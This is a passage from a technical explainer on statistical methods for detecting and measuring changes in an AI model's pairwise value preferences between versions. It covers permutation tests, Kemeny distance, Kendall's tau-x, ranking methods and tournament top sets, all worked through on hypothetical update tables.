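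Rastogi and colleagues therefore use a permutation test in their experiments. For each pair, the test pools the choices from both versions and randomly reassigns them, keeping the original number for each version. It then recalculates T, and repeats the process several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which T exceeds the observed value. In the example, a large-sample approximation puts the 5% cutoff at about 1.4 for update 1 and 1.5 for update 2. Update 1's T of 4.8 is well above its cutoff and update 2's T of 1.1 is below, which agrees with the chi-squared test.

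### How small a change the test can find

Rastogi and colleagues prove that their test reliably detects a difference of size ε once ε² is larger than a constant divided by nK, where n is the number of choices per pair and K is the number of items. The smallest detectable difference therefore shrinks with the square root of both n and K. More items help because each adds pairs, and small changes on many pairs add up faster than the noise does. Testing for a change takes about 1/(Kε²) choices per pair, while estimating every win rate to within ε takes about log(K)/ε².

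The chi-squared approximation gives a rough estimate of how large a shift the test can detect. Suppose an update shifts every pair's win rate by the same amount, the win rates are near 50%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. With four values and 100 choices per pair, the shift must be about 11 percentage points, or about 7.5 points with 200 choices per pair. With 50 items and 100 choices per pair, about 2.3 points are enough.

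Assuming that a ranking exists would not help much. Even if both tables are known to satisfy weak or moderate stochastic transitivity, no test can improve on the 1/(nK) rate by more than a constant factor. For strong transitivity and for models with one score per item, a better rate remains possible in theory, but Rastogi and colleagues found no test that achieves it. In their simulations, their test was equally sensitive whether or not the data came from such models.

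### Ratings against comparisons, and football seasons

Rastogi and colleagues applied the permutation test to an older dataset of six experiments, each with 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers compared two items directly, for example by saying which of two photographed people was older. Others gave each item a number, which the researchers converted into comparisons. Over all 74 items, the 2,017 direct comparisons differed from the 1,671 converted ones (p = 0.003). Two versions of a model may likewise differ only because one was asked for ratings and the other for forced choices.

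The photograph experiment seems to account for much of the result. Its p-value is 0.001, while the others range from 0.083 for advertising taglines to 0.75 for distances between cities. Rastogi and colleagues observe that the more subjective tasks have lower p-values, but only the photograph experiment is significant on its own.

The second application tested whether the relative strength of teams in four European football leagues changed between the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons. The p-value was 0.971 for all 67 teams together, and no league was significant on its own. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because two teams meet only twice a season and the test does not count draws. Researchers who study models can avoid this problem by asking more questions.

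### Which pairs changed

Once the overall test rejects, each pair's contribution to the chi-squared sum indicates where the change happened. The critical value for a single pair at the 5% level is 3.84, but six separate tests at that level would give at least one false alarm in about 26% of cases where nothing changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the critical value to about 7.0 for six pairs. Update 1's three altered pairs all exceed this, with contributions of 11.3, 11.3 and 8.4. Update 2's largest contribution, 5.8 for honesty over fairness, would be significant alone but is below the corrected value.

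Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, combined it with a permutation test for seven features of prompt wording. If update 2 had 200 choices per pair and the same win rates, Holm's method would find a change only in the choice between honesty and fairness, although the overall test would easily reject the hypothesis of no change. A researcher can therefore be confident that preferences have changed without being able to identify most of the pairs involved.

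Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00004 for each pair. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs flagged as different. Trhlik and colleagues used it to find which outcomes changed rank when the model's task changed.

### Several answers to one wording

All 100 choices per pair in the example answer the same wording, so the tests show a change for that wording only. Using several wordings solves this problem, but answers to the same wording are not independent evidence about how the model weighs two values. An update could make the model favour honesty more in one wording and less in another, with no change on average. A test that counts every answer separately would then reject the null hypothesis if each wording had enough answers.

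*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in capability tests, where several questions may concern one text. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Suppose the researcher had asked each of ten wordings ten times and obtained update 1's win rates. If the true effect of the update varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, the chi-squared sum would fall from 31 to about 20, which is still significant. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would fall to about 9.

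The permutation test can handle this by swapping all the answers to a wording together. The computer flips a coin for each wording to decide whether to swap the two versions' answers, then recalculates the statistic. Rastogi and colleagues apply the same principle to people who rank many items at once, shuffling whole rankings because the comparisons within one ranking depend on each other. Five wordings allow only 16 distinct arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or about 6%, however many answers the model gives. *Mind the Gap* used five templates per pair of values. A result at the 5% level requires at least six wordings, and 20 or more would be far better.

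Miller's sample-size formula shows how to divide the answers. To detect a shift of δ on one pair with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of wordings must be about

7.85 × ( ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m ) / δ²,

where m is the number of answers per wording, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of single answers within a wording for the two versions, and ω is the standard deviation of the true change across wordings. Take a shift of 10 points, an ω of 15 points and a variance of 0.2 for both versions. The researcher then needs 332 wordings answered once, 50 wordings answered ten times, or 24 wordings answered 50 times. The last option takes 1,200 answers per version and the first only 332, so new wordings are worth more than repeats. Miller also advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, because this can turn random variation within a question into larger differences between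 questions.

It is unclear how much wording affects value choices. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between names, numbers and fictional cities in 50 paraphrases and found that small changes in wording could shift outcomes considerably. Their significance tests counted each pair only once, although each had up to 100 answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), results varied by only 1.8% across five wordings when models selected an action that matched a value, compared with 9.3% for a questionnaire. Trhlik and colleagues found that paraphrasing produced a significant change in 3 of 30 tests on Llama 3.3 70B, barely more than expected by chance.

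Researchers can measure how much wording affects their own items before choosing a design. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the spread over ten repeats of one prompt with the spread over 30 variants. Paraphrasing a question does not test the effect of placing it inside a task. When Trhlik and colleagues placed the same choice inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, 22 of 60 tests on Llama 3.3 70B were significant. Findings from bare questions may therefore not apply to a model's normal work.

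### What a significant result leaves open

A significant result means that the two tables differ, but it does not show how. Update 1's new cycle and update 3's reversed ranking both lead to rejection, and update 2's weaker preferences would too with enough choices. The size of the statistic does not reliably show the kind of change either. In update 1, honesty over care contributes 11.3 and honesty over autonomy 8.4, but only the second pair changed its winner. Counting such reversals requires a measure of distance between the two sets of preferences.

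As with the deficit test, large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. With 50 items, about 520 choices per pair would usually detect a shift of one percentage point on every pair. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses an even more sensitive permutation test, which compares the probabilities a model gives to its first output token. This test is useful for finding out whether a provider has altered a model without notice, but those probabilities can change without changing any choice between values.

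## Counting reversed preferences: the Kemeny distance

The Kemeny distance counts the preferences that reversed between two versions. It compares the two majority relations one pair of items at a time and adds 2 when the versions prefer opposite items, 1 when one version has a preference and the other is tied, and 0 when they agree. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell developed it around 1960 as a distance between rankings.

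To write this as a formula, let a_ij be 1 if item i beats item j in the old version, −1 if it loses and 0 if the two are tied, and let b_ij be the same score for the new version. The distance is

d = ½ Σ |a_ij − b_ij|,

summed over every cell of the table. Each pair occupies two cells, (i, j) and (j, i). A reversal changes both by 2, which comes to 2 after halving. A tie against a preference changes both by 1, which comes to 1. A tie is therefore worth half a reversal.

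Update 1 reverses only the baseline's preference between honesty and autonomy, so its distance from the baseline is 2. Update 2 reverses no preferences and has a distance of 0. Update 3 reverses all six and has a distance of 12, the maximum for four items.

### Kendall's tau and tau-x

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938, uses the same comparison. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs on which two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of pairs. Update 1 agrees with the baseline on five pairs and disagrees on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau uses all six preferences, whereas Spearman's correlation for the same two versions was either 1 or 0.4, depending on which preference in the cycle the researcher ignored.

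Ties complicate the calculation. Kendall's general formula, which Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano (2014), in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*, set out, is

τ = Σ a_ij b_ij / √( Σ a_ij² × Σ b_ij² ).

A tie scores 0, so it drops out of the numerator and also shrinks the denominator. If a version is tied on every pair, the formula divides zero by zero, even when the researcher compares that version with itself. In 2002 Edward Emond and David Mason solved this by scoring a tie as 1 in both cells. Their coefficient, tau-x, is a rescaled Kemeny distance, as Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, explain:

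τ_x = 1 − 2d / ( K(K − 1) ).

Suppose one version has a preference on all six pairs, while the other agrees on four and is tied on two. Kendall's formula gives a tau of 0.82. Tau-x is 0.67, the same as for one reversed pair, because two ties count as much as one reversal. Without ties, tau and tau-x are equal.

### The axioms behind the distance

Kemeny and Snell derived the distance from a list of conditions that any reasonable distance between rankings should meet:

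- It is a metric. It is zero only for identical rankings, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third ranking is never shorter.
- It adds up along a path. If ranking B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. B lies between them if it never departs from a preference that A and C share, and never goes beyond the two where one of them is tied.
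- Renaming the items changes nothing.
- If two rankings differ only within a block of consecutive items, the items above and below the block don't affect the distance.
- The smallest distance above zero is 1.

They proved that only one distance meets all five. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, showed that the condition about blocks is unnecessary because the other four imply it. Their argument takes three neighbouring items in the order x, y, z and reverses them by swapping neighbours. This takes three swaps, which can be done in two ways: upper two positions, lower two, upper two, or lower two, upper two, lower two. All the intermediate rankings lie between the start and the end, so both routes must have the same total length. Two upper swaps and one lower swap therefore add the same distance as one upper swap and two lower swaps, so every swap of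 neighbours adds the same distance wherever it happens in the ranking.

Spearman's approach fails the path condition. *Is the preference of the majority representative?* (Bhattacharya and Gravel, 2021) gives an example with the rankings abc, bac and cba. The second lies between the other two, but the Spearman distance from the first to the last is 2.83, while the two steps through the second add up to 3.86. The Kemeny distances for the two steps are 2 and 4, which add up to the distance of 6 between the first and the last.

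### Why cycles do not matter

The formula compares one pair at a time and doesn't use an item's position, so it also works when the preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Bogart extended the theory in *Preference Structures I* (1973), on transitive relations, and *Preference Structures II* (1975), on asymmetric relations. In an asymmetric relation, if A beats B, then B does not beat A. A majority relation without ties is asymmetric even if it has a cycle.

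A relation with a cycle has no consecutive items, so the condition about blocks makes no sense for it, but the other four still apply. Bhattacharya and Gravel prove a result that covers all relations, including those with cycles. If a measure is symmetric, is zero only for identical relations and adds up along paths, it must be a sum of fixed positive weights, one for each ordered pair on which the two relations differ. The triangle inequality (the rule about detours) then follows and need not be assumed. The condition on renaming makes all the weights equal, and the choice of unit sets them to 1, which gives the Kemeny distance.

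A small example shows why the distance added by reversing one pair cannot depend on the other pairs. Let a be the distance added by reversing honesty against care, and b the distance added by reversing autonomy against fairness. Let a′ and b′ be the same distances when the other pair has already been reversed. Reversing both pairs adds a + b′ in one order and b + a′ in the other, and these must be equal. There are also two ways to get from a relation with only the first pair reversed to one with only the second reversed, and their total distances, a + b and b′ + a′, must be equal too. Both equations hold only if a = a′ and b = b′. The argument works only if every intermediate relation is allowed, so it is simpler for majority relations than for rankings, where reversing a single pair often produces a cycle.

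Update 1 is an example of this. It differs from the baseline only in putting autonomy above honesty. No ranking can differ from the baseline on that pair alone, because a ranking that puts autonomy above honesty must also put autonomy above care or care above honesty. Update 1 still satisfies the path condition. It lies between the baseline and update 3, since its distances from them, 2 and 10, add up to 12, the distance between the baseline and update 3.

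Tau-x also has a geometric meaning for relations with cycles. Zwicker's *Universal and Symmetric Scoring Rules for Binary Relations* places every relation among K items at a corner of a cube with K(K − 1) dimensions, one for each ordered pair. The coordinate is 1 if the relation contains the pair and −1 if not. When every pair has a winner or a tie, these coordinates are the same scores that Emond and Mason use, so tau-x is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of two relations. It is 1 for identical relations and −1 for opposite ones.

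Bhattacharya and Gravel's main theorem also supports using the majority relation. Suppose a researcher asks a version about all six pairs 100 times and treats each pass through the pairs as a separate relation. The majority relation then has the smallest total distance to the 100 passes for every choice of weights. In update 1, the passes are on average 3.3 away from it. The closest ranking would be further from the passes on average, which matters when a researcher still needs to rank the values.

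### Pairs near an even split

The majority relation ignores the size of a win, so a small shift near 50% can count as a full reversal. If a model prefers honesty to autonomy 51% of the time before an update and 49% after it, the distance is 2, even though the two versions are almost identical. If autonomy's true win rate over honesty in update 1 were 55%, a second run would give honesty a majority 13% of the time.

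One remedy is to treat near-even pairs as ties. With 100 choices per pair, the researcher could count a preference only if one item wins at least 60% of the time, which is two standard errors from an even split. Update 1's reversal then becomes a tie, and its distance from the baseline falls to 1. Update 2 now has ties on honesty against autonomy and autonomy against fairness, so its distance rises from 0 to 2. Update 3 has two ties and four reversals, so its distance is 10.

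The cutoff moves the problem to a different win rate. An exact binomial test at the 5% level requires 61 wins out of 100. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 61 turns four more preferences into ties across update 2 and the baseline, and the distance between them rises from 2 to 4. A researcher should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing the data, state it, and report the distance for at least one other cutoff.

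Another cutoff, 75%, comes from research on summarizing preferences by groups of tied items. Romano and colleagues describe 100 judges of whom 51 prefer a to b. A method that looks for the table of preferences and ties closest to the observed shares counts this as a tie, because 0.51 is closer to 0.5, the value for a tie, than to 1. The same holds for any share between 0.5 and 0.75. A 75% cutoff would leave the baseline with only one preference, honesty over fairness, so it is too coarse for values that a model often chooses between almost evenly.

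A tie can also hide a cycle. With the 60% cutoff, honesty beats care and care beats autonomy in update 1, but honesty and autonomy are tied. The strict preferences no longer form a loop, but the relation is still not transitive, because transitivity would require honesty to beat autonomy. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, notes that ruling out strict cycles does not rule out these weaker cycles. The count of circular triads should therefore use the original majority relation.

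An even split does not always mean that the model is indifferent. Romano and colleagues, quoting Emond and Mason, call a tie a "positive statement of agreement". A 50% win rate supports that reading if it comes from 1,000 choices, but barely does if it comes from ten, and does not if the model always picks the letter B, whichever value it stands for. To distinguish these cases, Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, code a preference as 1 and 0 in a pair's two cells, a tie as ½ and ½, and an uncompared pair as 0 and 0. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between cells. A tie and an uncompared pair are each 1 away from either preference and 1 away from each other. Cook and colleagues prove that this is the only distance meeting their axioms for relations without cycles, but the sum can be calculated for any relation. A pair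 that is uncompared in both versions adds nothing to it, so the number of such pairs belongs in the report too.

### Large shifts that reverse nothing

The distance also stays the same when a win rate changes a lot without reversing the majority preference. In update 1, honesty's win rate over care and care's win rate over autonomy both rise from 65% to 85%, but neither change affects the distance.

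The remedy is to put win rates in the cells instead of 1, ½ and 0, and add up the absolute differences, counting each pair once:

d_w = Σ |p_ij − q_ij|,

where p and q are the win rates in the old and new versions. If every win rate were 0 or 1, this sum would equal the number of reversed pairs, or half the Kemeny distance. It is 0.6 for update 1, 0.5 for update 2 and 2.0 for update 3.

| Difference from the baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
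|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Kemeny distance | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Tau-x | 0.67 | 1 | −1 |
| Kemeny distance, ties below 60% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Kemeny distance, ties below 61% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Summed win-rate differences | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Only the win-rate distance shows that update 2 lies between the baseline and update 3. On every pair, update 2's win rate is exactly a quarter of the way from the baseline's to update 3's, so update 2 is 0.5 from the baseline and 1.5 from update 3, out of a total of 2.0. If these were successive releases, update 2 would be the first step towards a complete reversal of the model's priorities, yet its Kemeny distance from the baseline would still be 0.

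The win-rate distance, however, puts update 1 and update 2 close together, although only update 1 has reversed a preference and formed a cycle. It makes sense to report both distances.

### Weights and normalisation

The condition on renaming requires every pair to count equally, but a developer may care more about a reversal between honesty and autonomy than about one between two minor values. Bhattacharya and Gravel's result lets each pair have its own weight while keeping the path condition, and one of Can and Storcken's examples counts a pair twice if it includes a chosen item. If honesty is that item, update 1's distance rises from 2 to 4 and update 3's from 12 to 18. The researcher should set the weights before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards could make almost any update look large or small.

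In *Comparing orders, rankings, queues, tournaments and lists*, Can and Storcken also study distances in which a swap near the top of a ranking can count for more than one near the bottom, but a relation with a cycle may have no top option. *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations* proposes distances that depend on what the preferences imply about choices from larger sets of options, but only for relations without cycles. In update 1, each of honesty, care and autonomy loses to one of the others, so the majority relation does not determine which of the three the model would choose.

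To compare Kemeny distances across studies with different numbers of items, the researcher can divide each distance by its maximum, K(K − 1). This gives 0.17 for update 1, 0 for update 2 and 1 for update 3. Two unrelated sets of preferences would score about 0.5, because they would agree on half the pairs by chance. Weighting the pairs also changes the maximum. Counting honesty's pairs twice raises it from 12 to 18, and raises update 1's score from 0.17 to 0.22. If one version gave no valid answers for a pair, the researcher should leave that pair out of both the distance and the maximum.

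Dividing the win-rate distance by the number of pairs gives the average change in win rate, which is 10 points for update 1, 8 for update 2 and 33 for update 3. The theoretical maximum of 100 points is a poor comparison for update 3 because the baseline's preferences are mild. Even swapping the two options' win rates in every pair would change them by only 35 points on average.

### The distance between two runs of the same model

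Both distances are usually above zero even when nothing has changed. If the win rates in the table were the true ones, two runs of the baseline with 100 choices per pair would have an average Kemeny distance of about 0.1. For update 2, which has several pairs close to an even split, the average would be 1.3, and about 60% of repeat runs would differ from the first on at least one pair. The noise depends on how close the model's choices are to an even split, so a single noise estimate won't work for all versions.

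The win-rate distance has a higher floor because every pair adds some noise. Two runs of the baseline would be 0.31 apart on average and more than 0.48 apart about one time in 20, so update 2's distance of 0.5 is barely above the range expected from an unchanged model. The total noise also grows with the number of items. With 50 items, 100 choices per pair and win rates near 50%, two runs of the same model would be about 69 apart, or 5.6 percentage points per pair. Four times as many choices per pair would halve both figures.

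A bootstrap can give an interval for either distance. The computer draws 100 choices with replacement from the model's 100 for each version and pair, recalculates the distance, and repeats this several thousand times. If the model answered several wordings, the computer should draw whole wordings, as in the permutation test. For update 1 against the baseline, about 78% of the resamples give a Kemeny distance of 2, and 13% give 0. The middle 95% of the distances run from 0 to 4, so the data are compatible with no reversal.

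For the win-rate distance, resampling adds noise to the observed difference. The observed distance for update 1 is 0.6, but the resampled distances average 0.75, and the middle 95% run from about 0.5 to 1.0. Subtracting each of these limits from twice the observed distance corrects for this shift and gives a better interval, 0.2 to 0.7. The correction is approximate, because an absolute difference can't fall below zero, so noise on an unchanged pair always increases it.

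When possible, the researcher should also run the baseline twice under the same conditions and report the distance between the two runs next to the distance to the update. A bootstrap reproduces only the randomness in the recorded answers, whereas a second run can also pick up changes in the model's hosting or settings between runs.

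## Ranking the values anyway, and what the ranking hides

The distances compare two versions without ranking their values, but a developer may still need a ranking, for instance to check a model's priorities against the order in a published policy. Several methods produce a ranking from a table of win rates. They agree when the preferences are consistent, but for update 1 their results range from an unchanged ranking to a three-way tie.

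### Wins, contradictions and scores

The Copeland method sorts the items by how many others they beat, the same counts that go into the formula for circular triads. In update 1, honesty, care and autonomy have two wins each, so the method leaves them tied. Software usually breaks such ties arbitrarily (Phung and Hamel, 2026, *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*). Breaking them alphabetically would rank update 1 as autonomy, care, honesty, fairness. That order contradicts two of the three preferences in the cycle, and its Kendall's tau with the baseline is 0.

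A Slater order contradicts as few majority preferences as possible, which makes it the ranking with the smallest Kemeny distance to the majority relation. Update 1 has three equally good Slater orders, one for each preference in the cycle that a ranking can ignore:

- honesty, care, autonomy, fairness (contradicts autonomy over honesty)
- care, autonomy, honesty, fairness (contradicts honesty over care)
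- autonomy, honesty, care, fairness (contradicts care over autonomy)

The first is the baseline order, so its tau with the baseline is 1. The other two each reverse two of the baseline's six pairs, so each has a tau of 1/3.

The weighted Kemeny order takes the size of each majority into account. The cost of a ranking is

cost = Σ |m_ij|, summed over the pairs on which the ranking contradicts the majority,

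where m_ij is the margin. In update 1, putting honesty above autonomy costs 0.10, because autonomy won 55 to 45. Contradicting either of the other two preferences costs 0.70. The baseline order is therefore the only Kemeny order.

Madarasi (2026) proves in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that minimizing this cost is the same as minimizing the number of individual choices a ranking contradicts. Any ranking of update 1 must contradict at least 165 of the 600 choices, because that many went against the majority for their pair. The Kemeny order contradicts 175, and the other two Slater orders contradict 235.

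The same order contradicts 195 choices in the baseline, so by this count it fits update 1 better than the baseline, even though the baseline has no cycle. This is because the lopsided preferences for honesty over care and care over autonomy add 40 choices that agree with the ranking, while the reversal removes only 20. A small number of contradicted choices therefore does not show that the preferences are free of cycles.

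Sorting the items by their Borda or Bradley–Terry scores also gives a ranking. In the table, H, C, A and F stand for honesty, care, autonomy and fairness.

| | Baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland wins (H, C, A, F) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Slater orders | HCAF | HCAF, CAHF, AHCF | HCAF | FACH |
| Weighted Kemeny order | HCAF | HCAF | HCAF | FACH |
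| Choices the Kemeny order contradicts, of 600 | 195 | 175 | 245 | 205 |
| Choices won, of 300 (H, C, A, F) | 210, 170, 130, 90 | 210, 170, 130, 90 | 180, 160, 140, 120 | 90, 130, 170, 210 |

### When the methods agree

If the majority relation has no cycles and no ties, exactly one ranking agrees with every majority preference, so it is the only Slater order and the only Kemeny order. The Copeland method gives the same ranking, because the first item beats all the others, the second beats all but the first, and so on. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) call this condition strict stochastic transitivity (SST) in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*. Other papers use SST for strong stochastic transitivity, which the methods do not need to agree. For example, Update 2 fails the strong condition, yet all the methods rank it the same way.

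Ties between pairs can make the best order ambiguous, even when the preferences are otherwise transitive. In that case, any ranking that respects all the strict preferences is a Kemeny order.

The Borda ranking is guaranteed to agree with the pairwise preferences only under strong transitivity, where a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every other item, so its average win rate is at least as high. Without strong transitivity, Borda can contradict an order that has no cycles. For example, if honesty beats both care and autonomy 51% of the time, and care beats autonomy 90% of the time, honesty's Borda score is 51 and care's is 69.5, so Borda ranks care first even though honesty beats both other values. Among the fast approximate methods that Phung and Hamel compare, only Copeland's always puts an item that beats all the others in first place.

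### Why scores miss update 1

The changes in update 1 form a loop. Compared with the baseline, honesty wins 20 more choices against care, care wins 20 more against autonomy, and autonomy wins 20 more against honesty. Each value gains 20 wins and loses 20, so its total stays the same, and so does its Borda score, which is that total divided by 300. The same would be true for a loop with any number of items and any equal shift between them.

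The Bradley–Terry scores are also identical, for a less obvious reason. The model gives i a probability of e^{s_i} / (e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}) of beating j. Each win for i over j therefore adds s_i − log(e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}) to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fit maximizes. Adding up all the choices gives

log L = Σ W_i s_i − n Σ log(e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}),

where W_i is the number of choices that item i wins, n is the number of choices per pair, and the second sum runs over the pairs. The logarithm is the same whichever item wins, so the model's answers enter the formula only through the totals W_i. The baseline and update 1 have the same totals and the same n, so they have the same likelihood function and the same best scores.

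Those scores are 0.65 for honesty, 0.21 for care, −0.21 for autonomy and −0.65 for fairness. They predict that honesty beats autonomy 70% of the time, which is close to the baseline's 65% but far from update 1's 45%. They also predict that honesty beats care 61% of the time, compared with 85% in update 1. A chi-squared test of the predicted against the actual win rates gives about 3 for the baseline and 81 for update 1, with a critical value of 7.8. Researchers who publish Bradley–Terry scores should also publish the fit statistic, because the scores alone don't show this change.

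Equal sampling matters because the second term of the formula depends on how often the researcher asked about each pair. If one version refuses more often on some pairs, n differs across pairs and versions, and equal totals no longer guarantee equal scores. Equal sampling also makes Bradley–Terry scores rank the items in the same order as Borda scores. The best fit predicts each item's total exactly, and with equal sampling an item with a higher score always has a higher predicted total.

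Other scores have the same limitation. Least-squares scores fitted to the margins, which are used to split preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part, are Borda scores on a different scale. Scores from Thurstone's model with equal variances do not depend only on the totals, but update 1 would barely change them.

### How hard the best order is to find

Copeland and Borda scores can be computed in one pass through the table. Slater and Kemeny orders require a search, and the number of possible rankings grows from 24 for four values to 3.6 million for ten and about 3 × 10^64 for 50. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In 2006 Alon and Conitzer independently proved that finding a Slater order is NP-hard too.

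A researcher who has one clean ranking for each prompt wording may want to combine them into a Kemeny order. With two wordings this is easy, because either ranking is already a Kemeny order. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the problem is hard for four rankings and every larger even number. The case of three stayed open until 2026, when Madarasi and Peters independently proved that it is also hard, in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*.

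Both proofs start from the known hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In Peters's version, whose main construction OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found, each node becomes six blocks of items with cyclic majority preferences. Two orders of the six blocks each contradict only three of the preferences between blocks, and these orders stand for the two groups. Each link adds two more items, which add fewer contradictions if the link's nodes are in different groups. The best ranking therefore gives the best division of the network. The difficulty comes from cycles that several orders resolve equally well, as the three Slater orders do in update 1. Zwicker likewise traces the difficulty of Kemeny's rule to the cyclic part of the preferences. Without that part, the Kemeny order is easy to compute and is the same as the Borda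 order.

Madarasi also shows that checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny order is hard, even when only three rankings are being combined, so there is no general shortcut for confirming that a heuristic has found the best one. The problem becomes easy if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on each pair. A ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so the three can't each appear in more than two thirds of the rankings, and no cycle is possible. This doesn't apply to separate forced choices, which can form a cycle with majorities of any size.

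These are worst-case results, and a few dozen values can usually still be solved exactly. The standard method is an integer program. It has a variable c_ij for each pair, equal to 1 if the ranking puts i above j and 0 otherwise, and it rules out loops by requiring

c_ij + c_jk + c_ki ≥ 1

for every three items, in both directions around the loop. Fifty values need 1,225 such variables. In Phung and Hamel (2025), *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem*, the researchers generated 2,400 random problems with 100 items each and solved them on a laptop with commercial software. All but four took less than 300 seconds, and those four combined only five rankings that were almost random.

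Dividing the items into blocks makes the search smaller. If every item in one block beats every item in another, the first block ranks above the second in every Kemeny order, so the software can solve each block separately. In update 1, fairness is a block of its own, which leaves six orders of the other three values to compare.

The guarantees for approximate methods are weak for this kind of data. For a table of win rates, the Copeland ranking contradicts at most nine times as many choices as the Kemeny order, and sorting by total wins contradicts at most five times as many, according to Phung and Hamel's 2026 paper. In update 1, even the reverse of the Kemeny order, the worst possible ranking, contradicts only 425 choices, 2.4 times the minimum, so any ranking would meet both guarantees.

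### Several best orders

The weighted Kemeny order of update 1 is unique because one of the three preferences in the cycle is much weaker than the others. If all three were 70%, the three Slater orders would have the same weighted Kemeny score, and there would be three Kemeny orders too.

Ties can have the same effect. Phung and Hamel give an example in which four voters rank eight candidates, and eight rankings are equally good. The eight rankings agree on 24 of the 28 pairs and differ only on the four where the votes are split two to two and the other preferences don't settle the order.

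An integer program normally returns one of these orders with no sign that the others exist. The choice can depend on the sequence in which the researcher listed the items. Two versions with identical win rates could therefore get different rankings, and the tau between those rankings would be below 1.

A researcher should therefore list all the optimal orders. With up to about eight values, a program can score every possible ranking (40,320 for eight). With more values, it can find one optimal order, exclude it, and search again, repeating until the best remaining score is worse. The program should use whole-number win counts, because rounding can make equal scores look slightly different.

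The list of optimal orders may be too long to print. A researcher can instead report the pairs that every optimal order ranks the same way. To test a pair, the researcher takes its order in one optimal ranking, requires the opposite order, and solves the problem again. If the new solution disagrees more with the pairwise preferences, all the optimal orders agree on that pair. For 50 values, this means solving the problem at most 1,225 more times.

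### Sets of top values

Tournament theory, the study of majority relations, also offers methods that select a set of top items without ordering them. These methods make update 1's change obvious.

The top cycle is the smallest group of items whose members all beat every item outside the group. Equivalently, it is the set of items that can reach every other item through a chain of wins (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026, *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*). It contains only honesty in the baseline and update 2, and only fairness in update 3. In update 1, it contains honesty, care and autonomy, because each loses to one of the others and all three beat fairness.

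The uncovered set can be smaller than the top cycle. One item covers another if it beats that item and everything that item beats, and the uncovered set contains the items that nothing covers. Equivalently, these are the items that reach every other item in at most two steps, according to *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025). For all four versions in the example, the uncovered set is the same as the top cycle. In update 1, honesty beats care and fairness directly and reaches autonomy through care, and the other two values in the cycle also reach every other value in at most two steps.

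The top cycle and the uncovered set would differ if an update had reversed only the baseline's preference for honesty over fairness. Honesty would then beat care, care would beat autonomy, autonomy would beat fairness, and fairness would beat honesty, so the top cycle would contain all four values. The uncovered set would leave out autonomy, because care beats autonomy and also beats fairness, the only value autonomy beats.

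*Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) notes that if one item beats all the others, both sets contain only that item. So if a model's top set grows from one value to several, the model no longer has a value that beats all the others.

The weighted uncovered set, which Contet and colleagues also study, uses the win rates. An item covers another if it wins at least half their direct choices and does at least as well against every other item. This set is more sensitive because it can grow before any cycle appears. In update 2, honesty beats autonomy 55% of the time, but care beats autonomy 60% of the time, so honesty doesn't cover care and the set contains both. This is the same 5-point shortfall as in the strong-transitivity test, and it could be due to chance.

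*Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that items outside the top cycle don't affect which items the Copeland, Slater and uncovered-set methods put on top, so deleting fairness from update 1 would leave their top choices unchanged. Such items can affect which item has the highest Borda score. If care beat fairness every time and honesty beat it only 55% of the time, care would have the highest Borda score in update 1, with 200 wins to honesty's 185, even though the majority preference in each pair would be the same.

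Top sets are also useful when answers are missing. Contet and colleagues prove that an item is certain to be outside the top cycle exactly when some group excludes it and every member of that group is known to beat everything outside the group. Suppose update 1 had refused every choice between honesty and autonomy. Fairness would still be outside the top cycle, because the other three values all beat it. Honesty would be in it, since honesty would either win every comparison or be part of the cycle. Care and autonomy would be in it only if autonomy beat honesty, so the researcher would need more answers only for that pair.

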